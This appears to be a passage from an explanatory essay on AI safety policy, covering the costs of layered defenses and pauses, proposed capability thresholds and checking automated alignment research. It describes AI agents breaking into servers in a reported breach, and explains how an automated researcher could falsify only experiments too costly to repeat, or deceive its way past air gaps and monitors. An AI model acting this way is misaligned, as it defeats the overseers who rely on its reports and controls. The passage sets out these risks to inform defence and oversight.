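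Pressure like this is itself a shared cause of failure, because every layer slows the company down. An air gap delays researchers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. Removing biological knowledge makes a model less useful to scientists, and avoiding outcome-based training makes it less capable at almost everything. The same few executives control all four budgets and face the same deadline. They can weaken a layer without abolishing it by exempting one urgent project from the air gap, raising the threshold for an alert, or accepting a test result they would once have questioned. If such exceptions doubled each layer's failure rate, four otherwise independent layers would fail together 16 times as often.

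David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that rules and laws will not be sufficient unless the companies' culture changes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company put growth ahead of safety. No court had ruled on California's allegations.

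### The cost of waiting

Delay also carries risks. If the most careful developer stops and a less careful one overtakes it, the first powerful system may have weaker defenses than if nobody had stopped. Aschenbrenner has campaigned against a general pause in AI development. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger, and worries more about new weapons, destructive wars, and authoritarian governments using superintelligence to stay in power indefinitely.

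Pausing also uses up a company's lead. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, about a seventh of a six-month lead. A company that stops for every ambiguous alert may have no lead left when it finds a serious problem.

80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a pause that did nothing for security would mainly give China time to catch up.

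Pauses can also delay safety work. When OpenAI began moving its research to more secure systems in August, it put its safety and alignment projects first, a sensible rule for any pause.

Others doubt that the danger justifies stopping at all. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face breach acted of their own volition, and expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than people who warn of catastrophe suggest. It also mentions a suspicion that AI companies want to slow down to spend less on data centers. But a defender does not have to settle whether the agents acted of their own volition, since they broke into the same servers either way.

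These arguments are stronger against long, unilateral pauses than against short ones with a stated purpose. They also support preparing early, because a company that has already built an isolated cluster and written its safety case loses less time when it has to halt.

### Agreeing on thresholds

If rivals accepted the same thresholds, caution would put each of them at less of a disadvantage. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

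OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model before it crosses the first threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens.

Perplexity is an attractive trigger for safeguards because it improves fairly smoothly as models grow, but it has serious weaknesses. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through reinforcement learning without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the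 company can verify them. These weaknesses are presumably why OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. 80,000 Hours thinks a US AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Using the time for alignment research

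Aschenbrenner thinks the most important use of the margin is to have early superintelligence do alignment research, because people will not be able to align vastly superhuman systems on their own. He wants companies to commit a large share of their computing power to this research if necessary, leaving less for making models more capable.

He warns that alignment research may progress more slowly than capabilities research because it has fewer clear measures of success for automated researchers to work towards. Developers would also need a way to check research from systems that might be dishonest. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports a related warning from OpenAI that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI research as AI systems do more of it. The company says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

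Checking a sample of the work can easily miss falsified results. Suppose the automated researchers produce 1,000 results a week and falsify ten of them. If people repeat 20 experiments chosen at random, they have only an 18% chance of including a false one. For a 95% chance, they would have to repeat about 260. If a model could identify which experiments were too expensive to repeat, it could falsify only those, and repeating the others would never reveal it.

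A developer can do better by mixing in problems whose answers it already knows, provided the model cannot tell which ones they are. It can also ask another company's model, with different weaknesses, to repeat important experiments. It should avoid letting a system produce the main evidence for relaxing that system's own restrictions, because a single successful deception could then remove both the air gap and the monitors.

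A developer can use an automated researcher's work to strengthen the layers of defense fairly soon, but the developer needs results that are much harder to check before it can safely remove any layers. If the researcher designs a better monitor, people can plant known misbehavior and count how much of it the monitor catches, whatever the researcher's motives. They have no comparable test for a theory of why the next model will stay honest when nobody is watching.
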